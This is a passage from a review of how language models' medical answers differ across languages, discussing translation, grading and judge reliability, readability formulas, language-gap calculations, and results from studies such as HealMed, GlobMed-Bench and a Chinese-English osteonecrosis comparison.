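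The researchers then gave 14 models both the machine-translated and the expert-reviewed versions of the first two kinds of item. Scores shifted by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, and by less in the other five languages. These averages count rises and falls alike, so they do not show whether the models did better or worse. A mistranslation can make a question impossible to answer, but a stiff, literal translation may make it easier for a model that learned mostly from English, because the wording stays close to the original.

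Part of these shifts is probably chance. Each model answered each item only once, and most models ran with a setting that lets their answers vary. Four of the six datasets had 75 questions per language, so one changed answer moves a score by 1.3 points. Averaging the changes without regard to direction also prevents random ups and downs from cancelling out. The size of the shifts also does not match the amount of editing. Zulu had the largest shift although the experts changed only 1.1% of the words, while German had a smaller one although they changed 12.1% (some of that was formatting).

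Even so, part of a measured gap may come from the test rather than the model. This matters most for the strongest models, because the five best in *HealMed* had gaps of only 1.9 to 5.5 points between higher-resource and lower-resource languages. A different translation can change their scores on a single dataset by as much as the whole gap. Translation is much less likely to explain a gap of 20 points or more.

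Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a good translation. A Thai clinician told the *HealMed* team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai version, so Thai doctors often use the English word. Putting the English term back into a Thai question may make the question more natural, even though it looks less fully translated.

### Collecting and reading the answers

The instructions that come with a question can affect the result. Some researchers write them in the language of the question, while others always write them in English because models tend to follow English instructions better. Some models also reply in English unless told otherwise. Researchers must then decide whether to count a correct English reply to a Turkish question as a success, even though it would not help a patient who reads only Turkish.

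Software that grades answers can mark correct ones as wrong. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found this in a popular test of school mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much text online. The scoring program used the English number format, so it would read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Allowing for French number formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. After both changes, the gap between the languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

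In Bengali, models also often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which the program did not handle. With all the corrections, the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. A medical test that checks drug doses automatically could mark correct answers as wrong in the same way.

### Comparing the answers with each other

Researchers can compare a model's answers in two languages without needing a reference answer. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models 426 health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to divide each answer into five parts and judge whether each part of each non-English answer matched the same part of the English one. The table gives the share of parts that did not fully match, averaged over the four models.

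| Part of the answer | German | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Health benefits and outcomes | 42% | 54% | 49% |
| Guidelines and evidence | 54% | 63% | 58% |
| Individual considerations and caveats | 68% | 77% | 73% |
| Public health and professional advice | 61% | 67% | 59% |

The models therefore tended to give the same basic answer in each language but differed much more in the caveats and advice around it. Some differences could affect what a person does. An English answer described three to four cups of coffee a day as moderate and not linked to heart disease, while the Chinese answer defined moderate intake as one to two cups. In another case, the English answer described glacier milk powder as an unproven hangover remedy, but the Turkish answer stated that it can relieve symptoms.

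These percentages measure how often answers differed from the English ones, not how often they were wrong. Schlicht and colleagues counted a part as inconsistent if it contradicted the English, matched it only partly, covered something else or was missing. They did not check which answer was correct, so a mismatch could mean that the English answer was the worse one. They also did not reword the English questions and compare the answers, which would have shown how much answers vary within one language.

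GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect. When native speakers labelled a sample, their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for Chinese, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.50 for German. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o also divided German answers into parts less accurately than answers in the other languages, so the German figures are the least certain.

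### Using a model as the judge

Doctors' time is expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models. In languages with plenty of text, a good judge can come close to human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the best judge had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for the physicians themselves. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a judge and trained annotators agreed on about 95% of scoring decisions, and that agreement was only slightly lower in Chinese than in English. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a lower kappa of 0.649.

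How often an LLM judge agrees with experts also depends on whether it has to match any one expert or the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five LLM judges in 25 languages and found that their verdicts often changed with the language. Agreement across languages was low, with an average kappa of about 0.3. The judges were particularly inconsistent in low-resource languages, and using a larger model did not directly solve the problem.

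Many researchers do not check how well model judges work in the languages they score. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Fifteen relied on a single family of models. Eight did not compare the judge with people or known correct answers, and three of those eight were scoring text in low-resource languages. Some of the others checked the judge only in English. The review also cites evidence that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. If a judge scores Swahili answers too high, the gap between Swahili and English would look smaller than it is.

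The *HealMed* team compared its judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with medical experts on 45 answers each in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. Scores ran from 1 to 5.

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Answers where the two were within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% |
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% |

The experts rated the Japanese answers much higher than the Thai ones, but the judge scored them about the same. Different people rated each language, so the Japanese experts may have been more lenient. The sample was also chosen to cover a range of scores, so it cannot show the true difference between the languages. It does show that a judge's average score can match the experts' almost exactly in one language and differ considerably in another. The team did not check the judge in Swahili or Zulu, where the models' scores for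 open questions fell most.

A model judge can also miss a gap when all the answers are in English. Ahmed and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with questions in English and in Bangla written in Latin letters. Its scores were about 7 points lower for the Bangla questions when a model judge rated the answers, but 26 points lower when humans did. The judge compared English answers with English reference answers, so poor knowledge of Bangla cannot explain why it found a smaller gap. The researchers did not show it the questions, so it may have given credit to answers that resembled the reference without addressing the patient's question.

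### English reference answers

A reference answer written in one country can contain assumptions about that country's drugs, guidelines and services, and translation leaves them in place. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these assumptions in Japan. The researchers started with 79 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors list what a good answer to each conversation should and should not contain. One version of their test was a plain machine translation. For the other, Japanese physicians revised and approved changes that a model had drafted, such as replacing a foreign ambulance number with 119, the Japanese one, and American blood pressure categories with those of a Japanese medical society.

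The researchers scored 18 models on both versions. The rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.817), and the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the criteria with changed wording, the verdict on a model's answer changed in 17.7% of cases. Regrading the same material changed 7.3% of verdicts, so chance probably explains some of the changes but not most. A translated test may therefore be good enough to rank models and still penalise a particular answer that is correct in Japan. Better translation cannot settle whether doctors everywhere should accept the same reference answer, because that is partly a medical and moral question.

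### Readability formulas

Some qualities seem to need no judge or reference answer. Readability formulas, for example, estimate how hard a text is by counting words, sentences and syllables. The best known for English is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. The formula treats long words as hard, which is roughly right for English but not for languages that build long words from short, familiar parts. The ordinary Turkish word "evlerimizde" has five syllables, while its English translation, "in our houses", averages 1.3 syllables per word. Swahili and Zulu also express much of their grammar within words. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so even the word count depends on the software used to divide the text.

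Some languages have their own versions of the formula, but scores from different versions can't be compared directly. A common German version starts from 180 and multiplies syllables per word by 58.5. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 48 on the English formula and about 66 on the German one. A chatbot's German answers can therefore score higher than its English answers without being easier to read.

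Translating every answer back into English before measuring it makes the result depend partly on the translation software. Jin and colleagues used back-translation to compare the length of answers, where it probably distorts the result less. Asking native speakers to read the answers and explain what they would do next would be a better way to measure readability.

### Calculating the gap

When a test covers many languages, researchers often compare groups of languages instead of pairs. *HealMed* calculates a resource gap for each model:

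resource gap = mean score in higher-resource languages − mean score in lower-resource languages

Its higher-resource group is English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Its lower-resource group is Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

The resource gap needs reporting alongside the average because models with similar averages can have very different gaps. On the multiple-choice and inference items, two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemma-3-27B, averaged 65.0% and 65.3% over the nine languages. The resource gap was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 points for Gemma.

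The mean for each language group can be calculated from the overall average, A, and the gap between the two group means, G. Six of the nine languages are higher-resource, so A = (6H + 3L) / 9, where H is the higher-resource mean and L is the lower-resource mean. Substituting L = H − G gives H = A + G/3 and L = A − 2G/3. For Qwen, H is 65.0 + 8.9 = 73.9% and L is 65.0 − 17.9 = 47.1%. For Gemma, H is 68.5% and L is 58.8%.

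| Model | Average | Higher-resource | Lower-resource | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.0% | 73.9% | 47.1% | 70.4% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.3% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 49.8% |

The two models look equally good on average, but Qwen is about 5 points better in the higher-resource languages and Gemma is almost 12 points better in the others. The gap also varies within these groups. Qwen is better than Gemma in Thai, but in Zulu it scores about half as much. On a set of Zulu items with three options each, Qwen got 32.7% right, about what guessing would achieve.

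The size of the gap also depends on how researchers group the languages. Moving Thai to the higher-resource group would widen Qwen's gap from 26.8 to about 38 points and Gemma's from 9.7 to about 13.

A model can have a small gap between languages because it does badly in all of them. In the human ratings for *BanTMedQA*, a medical model called LLaVA-Med scored 5.75 out of 100 on English questions and 1.75 on questions in Bangla written in Latin letters, a gap of only 4 points.

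## Factual accuracy from one language to another

The strongest commercial models now answer medical questions almost as accurately in Chinese or Swahili as in English, and somewhat less accurately in Zulu. Many openly available models get far fewer questions right in Swahili and Zulu than in English, and a few do no better than guessing in Zulu. The best evidence for this is *HealMed*, published in August 2026.

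### Accuracy in nine languages

The researchers gave the 600 multiple-choice and inference questions in *HealMed*, which all have fixed options, to 14 models in all nine languages. Five of the models were proprietary, meaning that people can use them only through a company's own service. The other nine were open models, which anyone can download and run, and three of those had extra medical training. (One open model counts twice, because the team ran it with and without a reasoning step.)

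The table gives the share of correct answers for eleven of the models, averaged over the six sets of questions.

| Model | Released | English | Chinese | Swahili | Zulu | Loss in Zulu, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 78.6% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | December 2025 | 88.7% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 80.9% | 7.8 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 87.4% | 83.1% | 82.3% | 77.6% | 9.9 |
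| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 88.8% | 83.9% | 84.7% | 78.6% | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 85.8% | 83.0% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | March 2025 | 70.8% | 64.9% | 61.3% | 49.8% | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 77.4% | 75.2% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 29.9 |
| MedGemma 27B (open, medical) | May 2025 | 76.9% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 41.0% | 35.9 |
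| MediPhi (open, medical) | February 2025 | 65.7% | 44.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | December 2024 | 78.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning (open) | April 2025 | 81.8% | 77.1% | 65.6% | 30.3% | 51.5 |

The five proprietary models scored an average of 3.7 points lower in both Swahili and Chinese than in English, although Chinese has far more text online than Swahili. In Zulu, they scored an average of 9.4 points lower than in English.

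Their resource gaps ranged from 1.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures understate the loss in Zulu, because the lower-resource group also includes Thai and Swahili, where the same models did much better. With 600 questions per language, chance could easily produce a difference of two or three points for a single model, and a different translation can also change the scores. Neither is likely to explain all of Claude Sonnet 5's 13-point loss in Zulu.

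Across all 14 models, the average loss compared with English was between 2.1 and 3.8 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. No single model is typical of the Swahili and Zulu averages, because the nine open models lost about 22 points in Swahili and 40 in Zulu, several times as much as the proprietary ones. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 in Zulu, so the choice of model matters far more to a Zulu speaker than to an English speaker.

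Some of the worst Zulu scores are below chance. Without its reasoning step, Qwen3-32B got 4.0% of one set of Zulu exam questions right and 1.3% of another, while random guessing among four or five options would get at least 20%. The model must often have replied with something other than a valid option letter, possibly because the researchers cut its replies off after 32 tokens. Whatever the cause, a model that answers this way is of little use to a Zulu speaker, but its score is a poor measure of the medical knowledge it can use in Zulu.

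### Answers in the models' own words

*HealMed* tested ten of the models on its 400 open-ended questions, and GPT-5.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, agreement with medical consensus and safety. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. All eight open models scored lower in the lower-resource languages, by up to 1.38 points.

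In English, 10.3% of answers had an average score below 3, compared with 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The judge also flagged specific problems, mostly with language.

| Problem | Share of Swahili answers | Share of Zulu answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misleading medical terms | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Writing so poor that the meaning is hard to follow | 39.6% | 52.7% |
| Wrong language, or a confusing mixture of languages | 17.0% | 30.9% |
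| Safety score of 2 or lower | 16.6% | 22.5% |

A safety score of 2 means that following the answer could cause moderate harm or lead to an unsafe decision. These percentages combine all ten models, eight of them open, so they overstate the risk for someone using GPT-5.4. They also depend on a judge that no expert checked in Swahili or Zulu.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the judge. In English, it gave Gemini 3 Flash the lowest average of the ten models (3.74), below MediPhi, a very small model that scored 23 points lower than Gemini on the English questions with fixed options. The instructions were to give only the answer, so Gemini may have lost marks for being brief. The judge could also have favoured GPT-5.4, because both come from the same company. Comparing one model's scores across languages is probably safer than comparing different models, and the two proprietary models'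 scores do not fall in the lower-resource group.

Refusals explain very little of the gap. The researchers counted how often four proprietary models declined to answer and gave no useful information. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, refused 8 of 400 questions in Zulu, 6 in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused two questions in total across the nine languages, o4-mini refused one, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

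### Tests that did not start in English

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test, GlobMed-Bench, on 56 models in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. It draws on the same six sources of fixed-option questions as *HealMed* but uses 9,670 questions in each language. Every model answered every question five times, giving more than 32 million answers. Averaged over the languages, the 44 open models scored between about 15% and 75%, and the 12 proprietary models between 54.6% and 77.3%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. The newest models date from 2025, so the results are less current than those for the proprietary models in *HealMed*.

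Two of the six sets of questions come from Spanish medical exams, so Yang and colleagues compared scores on those with scores in Spanish instead of English. On the questions originally in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages than in English, even in high-resource ones such as German. On the Spanish questions, scores in the high-resource languages were much closer to those in Spanish. Nearly all the models scored far lower in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu in both comparisons.

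This suggests that tests written in English exaggerate the gaps between high-resource languages. Besides the translation errors described earlier, one reason may be that the questions resemble the English text that models learned from. The comparison is not conclusive, because the Spanish exams differ from the other questions in subject and difficulty. If models are best in English, using Spanish as the baseline would also make the gaps to other languages look smaller. But the test's original language cannot explain the large losses in the four African languages, which appear whichever language the questions were first written in.

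On one set of questions in GlobMed-Bench, Llama 3.3 unexpectedly scored higher in Wolof (69.3%) than in English (58.4%). These questions test whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a research finding or contradicts it. A model that does not understand a question may keep choosing the same option, and it will score well if that option is usually correct. The averages for low-resource languages may therefore be slightly too high for some models.

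Yang and colleagues also tested models on 30 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 again showed gaps between languages. However, a model judge scored the English answers while medical experts scored the others, so the difference in scorers may explain part of the gap.

A French study offers a stronger test of whether English has a real advantage. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 short case descriptions in French, covering 16 medical specialties. Two physicians then translated them into English and checked each other's translations, so any damage from translation would lower the English scores. Five models each diagnosed every case once in each language and gave their reasoning. The two physicians marked the answers out of 18,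 with 3 points for the diagnosis and 15 for the quality of the reasoning and writing.

| Model | Tested | Median score in English | Median score in French | Average advantage of English (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | July 2025 | 18 | 18 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.27) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2025 | 16 | 16 | 0.37 (0.10 to 0.64) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | August 2024 | 17 | 16 | 0.49 (0.25 to 0.73) |
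| BioMistral-7B | Summer 2024 | 9 | 8 | 0.78 (0.28 to 1.28) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 17 | 16 | 0.91 (0.66 to 1.17) |

Four of the five models did better in English than in French, but even the largest difference was only about 5% of the scale. For the diagnosis, the difference was statistically significant only for Llama, which earned full marks for 68.1% of its English diagnoses and 63.3% of its French ones. Llama, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 were also less likely in French to mention other conditions that could explain the symptoms, so a doctor using the answer might overlook one.

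The physicians often disagreed about these marks. Their agreement on whether a model had considered the right alternatives was only slightly better than chance (an average kappa of 0.12). They also knew which language they were reading. Most of o3's answers received full or nearly full marks in both languages, so these cases were probably too easy to reveal a small difference between its answers in the two languages. All five models are now old, and Bazoge and colleagues give no reason to think that the newest ones have a gap in French as large as Llama's.

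### English compared with Spanish and Chinese

Two studies that used questions closer to those the public asks also found small gaps when the languages were compared fairly. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) introduced VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines, and tested 13 models on it, seven in October 2024 and six in July 2025. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese.

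These averages do not measure a language gap directly, because the questions differ between languages and one set may be harder than another. The 1,340 English questions came from health authorities and from questionnaires in medical journals. The researchers built the 250 Spanish and 296 Chinese questions separately, from health authorities' material in those languages.

The result also depends on how the researchers asked the questions.

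| Instructions to the model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| Question with a few solved examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Question with a request to reason step by step | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

Spanish scores were higher than English ones when the prompt did not ask the model to reason step by step. The lower Spanish average comes entirely from the prompt that did (the last row of the table), and members of the public rarely make that request. In Chinese, much of the shortfall comes from one old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 88.4% in English and 45.5% in Chinese. Leaving it out reduces the average gap between English and Chinese from 6 points to about 3.

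For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues translated 100 questions so that all three languages had the same set, and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Neither model showed a significant difference between languages, though with only 100 questions the test could have missed a gap of a few points. English and Chinese results differed on at most 7% of the questions, mostly ones about safety and dosing, where a mistake can do the most harm. In one error from the full set, a model recommended two doses of a vaccine for people aged 15 and over, who need three. In another, a model did not identify a particular live vaccine as one that pregnant women should not have.

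Wu and colleagues, whose study includes the question about cranberries, did use the same 150 questions in English and Chinese. They typed them into the public websites of 11 chatbots in May 2025, so their results are closer to what an ordinary user would have seen. The chatbots gave the right yes-or-no answer 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese. When the researchers asked each chatbot to answer as a committee of medical experts, the scores were 91.5% in English and 91.8% in Chinese.

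The paper reports no significant effect of language, and its main statistical estimate of that effect is exactly zero. That estimate seems to describe only ChatGLM, the baseline model in the calculation, which scored the same in both languages. However, a rough calculation from the totals supports a similar conclusion, since it puts the true difference on the plain questions at probably between zero and 3 points. Yes-or-no questions are poor at detecting differences, because guessing gets half of them right and most of the chatbots already scored above 90%. They also show only whether the conclusion was correct, not whether the answer included the right warnings.

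### Health claims in 21 languages

The study with the most languages, *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025), is the hardest to interpret. It used 1,975 claims that British and European regulators allow food companies to make, such as the claim that calcium is needed for normal bones. GPT-4o-mini translated them into the other languages, and seven models judged whether the evidence supported each claim. Most of the models were small or cheap to run, and the strongest was GPT-4.1.

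Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish were also near the bottom. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English, but grammar may not be the cause, because languages that resemble English also tend to have more text online and are often easier to translate from English.

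Every claim in this part of the study was true, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The results measure how readily models accept true claims in each language, not how well they distinguish true claims from false ones. A model could score lower in Persian because it understood less or because it was more likely to reject any claim. When Garg and Fetzer tested the same models on a mix of 9,088 true and false public health claims in English, the models got between 28% and 44% of them wrong. High accuracy on approved claims in any language is therefore weak evidence that a model would reject a false cure.

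The researchers checked the translations by having GPT-4o-mini translate them back into English and measuring how similar the meaning was to the original. The average similarity was 0.91, where 1 is identical. This method would catch a badly garbled sentence but could miss one wrong medical term, particularly if the model made the same mistake in both directions. The study gives reasonable evidence that small models lose some accuracy in several widely spoken languages, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

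### Who is most affected

For someone using a strong model in a widely used language, the accuracy gap with English is now smaller than the model's error rate in English. Gemini 3 Flash got 11.3% of the fixed-option questions in *HealMed* wrong in English and 15.4% wrong in Chinese. Asking in English instead of Chinese would therefore remove only about a quarter of the errors. The questions are exam-style and often harder than those patients ask, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would give a patient wrong advice.

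In low-resource languages, results vary more between strong models. In Zulu, GPT-5.4 got 21.4% of the questions wrong, compared with 15.8% in English. Claude Sonnet 5, released three months later, got 27.4% wrong in Zulu, nearly twice its error rate of 14.2% in English. A newer model is therefore not always a better choice for a Zulu speaker. Zulu also has more data than most of the world's languages, with over 2,400 at the two levels below it on the scale described earlier. Yang and colleagues found that Wolof and Yoruba were difficult for every model they tested. *HealMed* does not include either language, so it is unclear whether the 2026 models have improved in them as much as they have in Swahili.

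The largest gaps are in open and smaller models, which poorer health systems may have good reasons to use. A clinic can run a small model on its own computer, without paying for each question or relying on an internet connection. Yang and colleagues chose small models for their training experiments partly because these suit places with little computing equipment. They also note that models with a reasoning step, which usually scored higher, need more computing power and take longer to answer. None of these studies recorded which models clinics in poorer countries use, and many patients there may use a free commercial chatbot instead.

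Age partly explains the contrast between proprietary and open models in *HealMed*. All the open models came out between September 2024 and May 2025, while four of the five proprietary ones are newer than that. But OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B came out in the same month, and they scored 77.6% and 30.3% in Zulu. Open models can do much better than those in *HealMed*. In GlobMed-Bench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7% over the 12 languages, less than three points below the best proprietary model, and its much smaller version, gpt-oss-20B, averaged 67.4%.

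Extra medical training does not reliably help in low-resource languages. In GlobMed-Bench, MedGemma 27B scored about six points higher on average than Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on, and scored higher in all 12 languages. But some other medical models scored more than 20 points below the general models they were based on. In *HealMed*, MedGemma also did worse than Gemma in Zulu, scoring 41.0% to Gemma's 49.8%. MedGemma got only 14.7% right on one set of Zulu questions, which is worse than guessing, so invalid replies probably explain some of its lower Zulu score. A clinic that compared the two models by their English scores would have chosen MedGemma, which might have left its Zulu-speaking patients worse off.

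## Completeness, practical guidance and tone

Two correct answers to the same question can differ greatly in how useful they are. If someone asks what a high blood sugar reading means, one answer might explain that a fasting level of 126 mg/dL or more on two occasions usually calls for diabetes tests. Another might say only that levels vary, that high ones can be a concern and that it is best to talk to a doctor. Only the first lets the reader compare their own result with a threshold. The scoring guide in *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes answers like these as examples. For next steps, "See a doctor" alone gets one of the two worst marks out of five, while advice to seek care if symptoms last more than 48 hours or a fever passes 38.5°C gets the best.

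A short answer can be complete. The scale in *HealMed* gives full marks to an answer that leaves out details the reader does not need, and 3 out of 5 to one that is partly correct but lacks useful information. Difficult wording can have the same effect as an omission, because a description of a warning sign is of little use to a reader who cannot understand it.

### Six leading models on a hip disease

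The most recent models have been nearly as accurate in Chinese as in English, but the practical help they give has differed more between the two languages. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on questions about a disease in which bone at the top of the thigh dies. The disease usually begins with hip pain, and without early treatment the joint can collapse. Patients' chances of keeping their own hip depend largely on how far the disease has advanced, so they need to know when to act as well as what the disease is.

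The researchers drew 36 patient questions from medical guidelines, search trends and social media, and three orthopaedic specialists adapted them into Chinese. Each model answered every question once in each language, with web search on where available. Two specialists then scored the 432 answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Every model had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5 in both languages. The specialists found false or unsupported statements in four of the 216 answers in each of English and Chinese. Actionability and the number of answers with a minor safety omission varied more. The table shows both, giving actionability as the range covering the middle half of each model's scores.

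| Model | Actionability, English | Actionability, Chinese | Minor omissions, English | Minor omissions, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 43–57% | 29–43% | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29–43% | 14–43% | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–43% | 29–43% | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29–43% | 29–43% | 2 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14–43% | 29–43% | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
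| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 14–43% | 14–43% | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

The actionability score is the share of seven checklist items that an answer satisfies, such as naming at least one action and breaking it into steps. The median answer satisfied only two or three items for every model and language. The checklist was designed for printed leaflets and gives points for visual aids, so the low scores partly reflect the format of chatbot answers. Scores fell in Chinese for ChatGPT and Claude but rose for Gemini, and the median for DeepSeek and Qwen rose from two items to three.

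On a broader 20-item quality checklist, ChatGPT's median score fell from 60% in English to 50% in Chinese. The other five models scored about 50% in either language, so ChatGPT's answers were better than theirs in English and about as good in Chinese.

A minor omission was missing safety information that was unlikely to delay care or lead to unsafe behaviour. Across the six models, 8 answers in English and 16 in Chinese had a minor omission, and ChatGPT and Claude account for all of the net increase. For a single model, a change from 1 to 5 could easily be chance, because a gap of this size would appear at least one time in eight even if there were no real difference between languages. The researchers work in Tianjin, so the specialists may also have noticed missing details more readily in Chinese.

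Accuracy scores would not have revealed any of this. Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation between an answer's actionability and its accuracy in either language. They also cite an older study of hearing loss in which ChatGPT-3.5 was equally accurate in English and Spanish but gave more actionable answers in English.

### Why 36 safe answers are weak evidence of safety

The specialists found no serious safety problems in any of the 432 answers. For an individual model, this is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model makes a serious error in a proportion p of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 36 answers is

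(1 − p)³⁶

This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/36), which is about 0.08. A model that made a serious error in 8% of its answers would therefore still make none in 36 answers about one time in twenty. The result rules out much higher error rates with reasonable confidence, but it does not rule out a rate of 5%, which would be alarming in a service with millions of users.

Combining the six models gives 216 answers per language and lowers the limit to about 1.4%. But this limit applies to the models' average, so one of them could be considerably worse. The models also answered the same 36 questions, so their answers are not fully independent. Both limits apply only to questions like these, about one disease.

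Serious errors are more common when the question is about changing medication. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* checked chatbots' answers about fasting with diabetes against international guidelines. Harmful or contradictory advice appeared in 11 of 138 English answers (8.0%) and 19 of 138 Arabic ones (13.8%). This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064), and completeness did not differ significantly between the languages. Gemini gave more harmful or contradictory answers in Arabic than in English (eight versus two), as did Copilot (six versus two), but ChatGPT gave fewer (five versus seven).

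### Answers that are too hard to read

None of the six models in the hip study met the researchers' readability target in either language. For English, the target was an American sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12). ChatGPT came closest, with a median at about twelfth-grade level, while Doubao's median was about grade 19, well beyond a first university degree.

Chinese and English readability scores come from different formulas and cannot be compared, but the models can be ranked within each language. ChatGPT's English answers were the easiest of the six to read, but its Chinese answers were the second hardest, after Claude's, on one of the two main Chinese scales. DeepSeek's answers were the easiest in Chinese, though still harder to read than the target. A patient who wants plain language may need a different chatbot in Chinese than in English.

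In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, Cheng, Anampa and colleagues similarly found that the chatbots' Spanish answers were generally of good quality but needed to be easier to read and act on.

An earlier comparison shows how a readability score can miss awkward language. In *Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC*, Joshi, Ha and colleagues (2024) used 16 common questions about childhood vaccines from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They put each question to GPT-4 three times in English and three times in Spanish, and two bilingual coders compared the 96 answers with the CDC's own.

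The two coders found almost no misinformation. Only three answers were marked as having "some misinformation", each by one coder. GPT-4's answers averaged about 96 out of 100 in both languages on a checklist of how easy they were to understand. Its English answers averaged a reading level of grade 12.8, compared with grade 7.9 for its Spanish answers.

The Spanish answers may not really have been five grades easier to read. The CDC's pages differed by almost as much, scoring at grade 12.1 in English and 7.2 in Spanish. The simplest explanation is that the Spanish readability formula gives lower grades to similar material.

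The coders also noticed problems that neither the formula nor the checklist measured. Some Spanish sentences followed English word order, and some answers used formal words where everyday ones would have worked, such as "patógeno" (pathogen) instead of "infección" (infection). A few put English terms such as "herd immunity" in quotation marks although Spanish equivalents exist. These faults may be less common in models newer than GPT-4.

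### When Chinese answers lose less information

*MIRA* is a larger test of how much useful information answers contain. Xu and colleagues began with 60 low-risk questions on subjects such as vaccines, cancer screening and osteoporosis. They wrote each one in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial style, and in wording that suggested high or low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information). Combining these versions with three question formats and three ways of framing the request produced 4,320 prompts.

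In the high-literacy version of one question, the user asks about age restrictions for the "9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine" and its "mechanism of immune protection". The colloquial low-literacy version begins, "What ages can people get the 9-type HPV shot". The researchers expected a good answer to each version to contain the same information.

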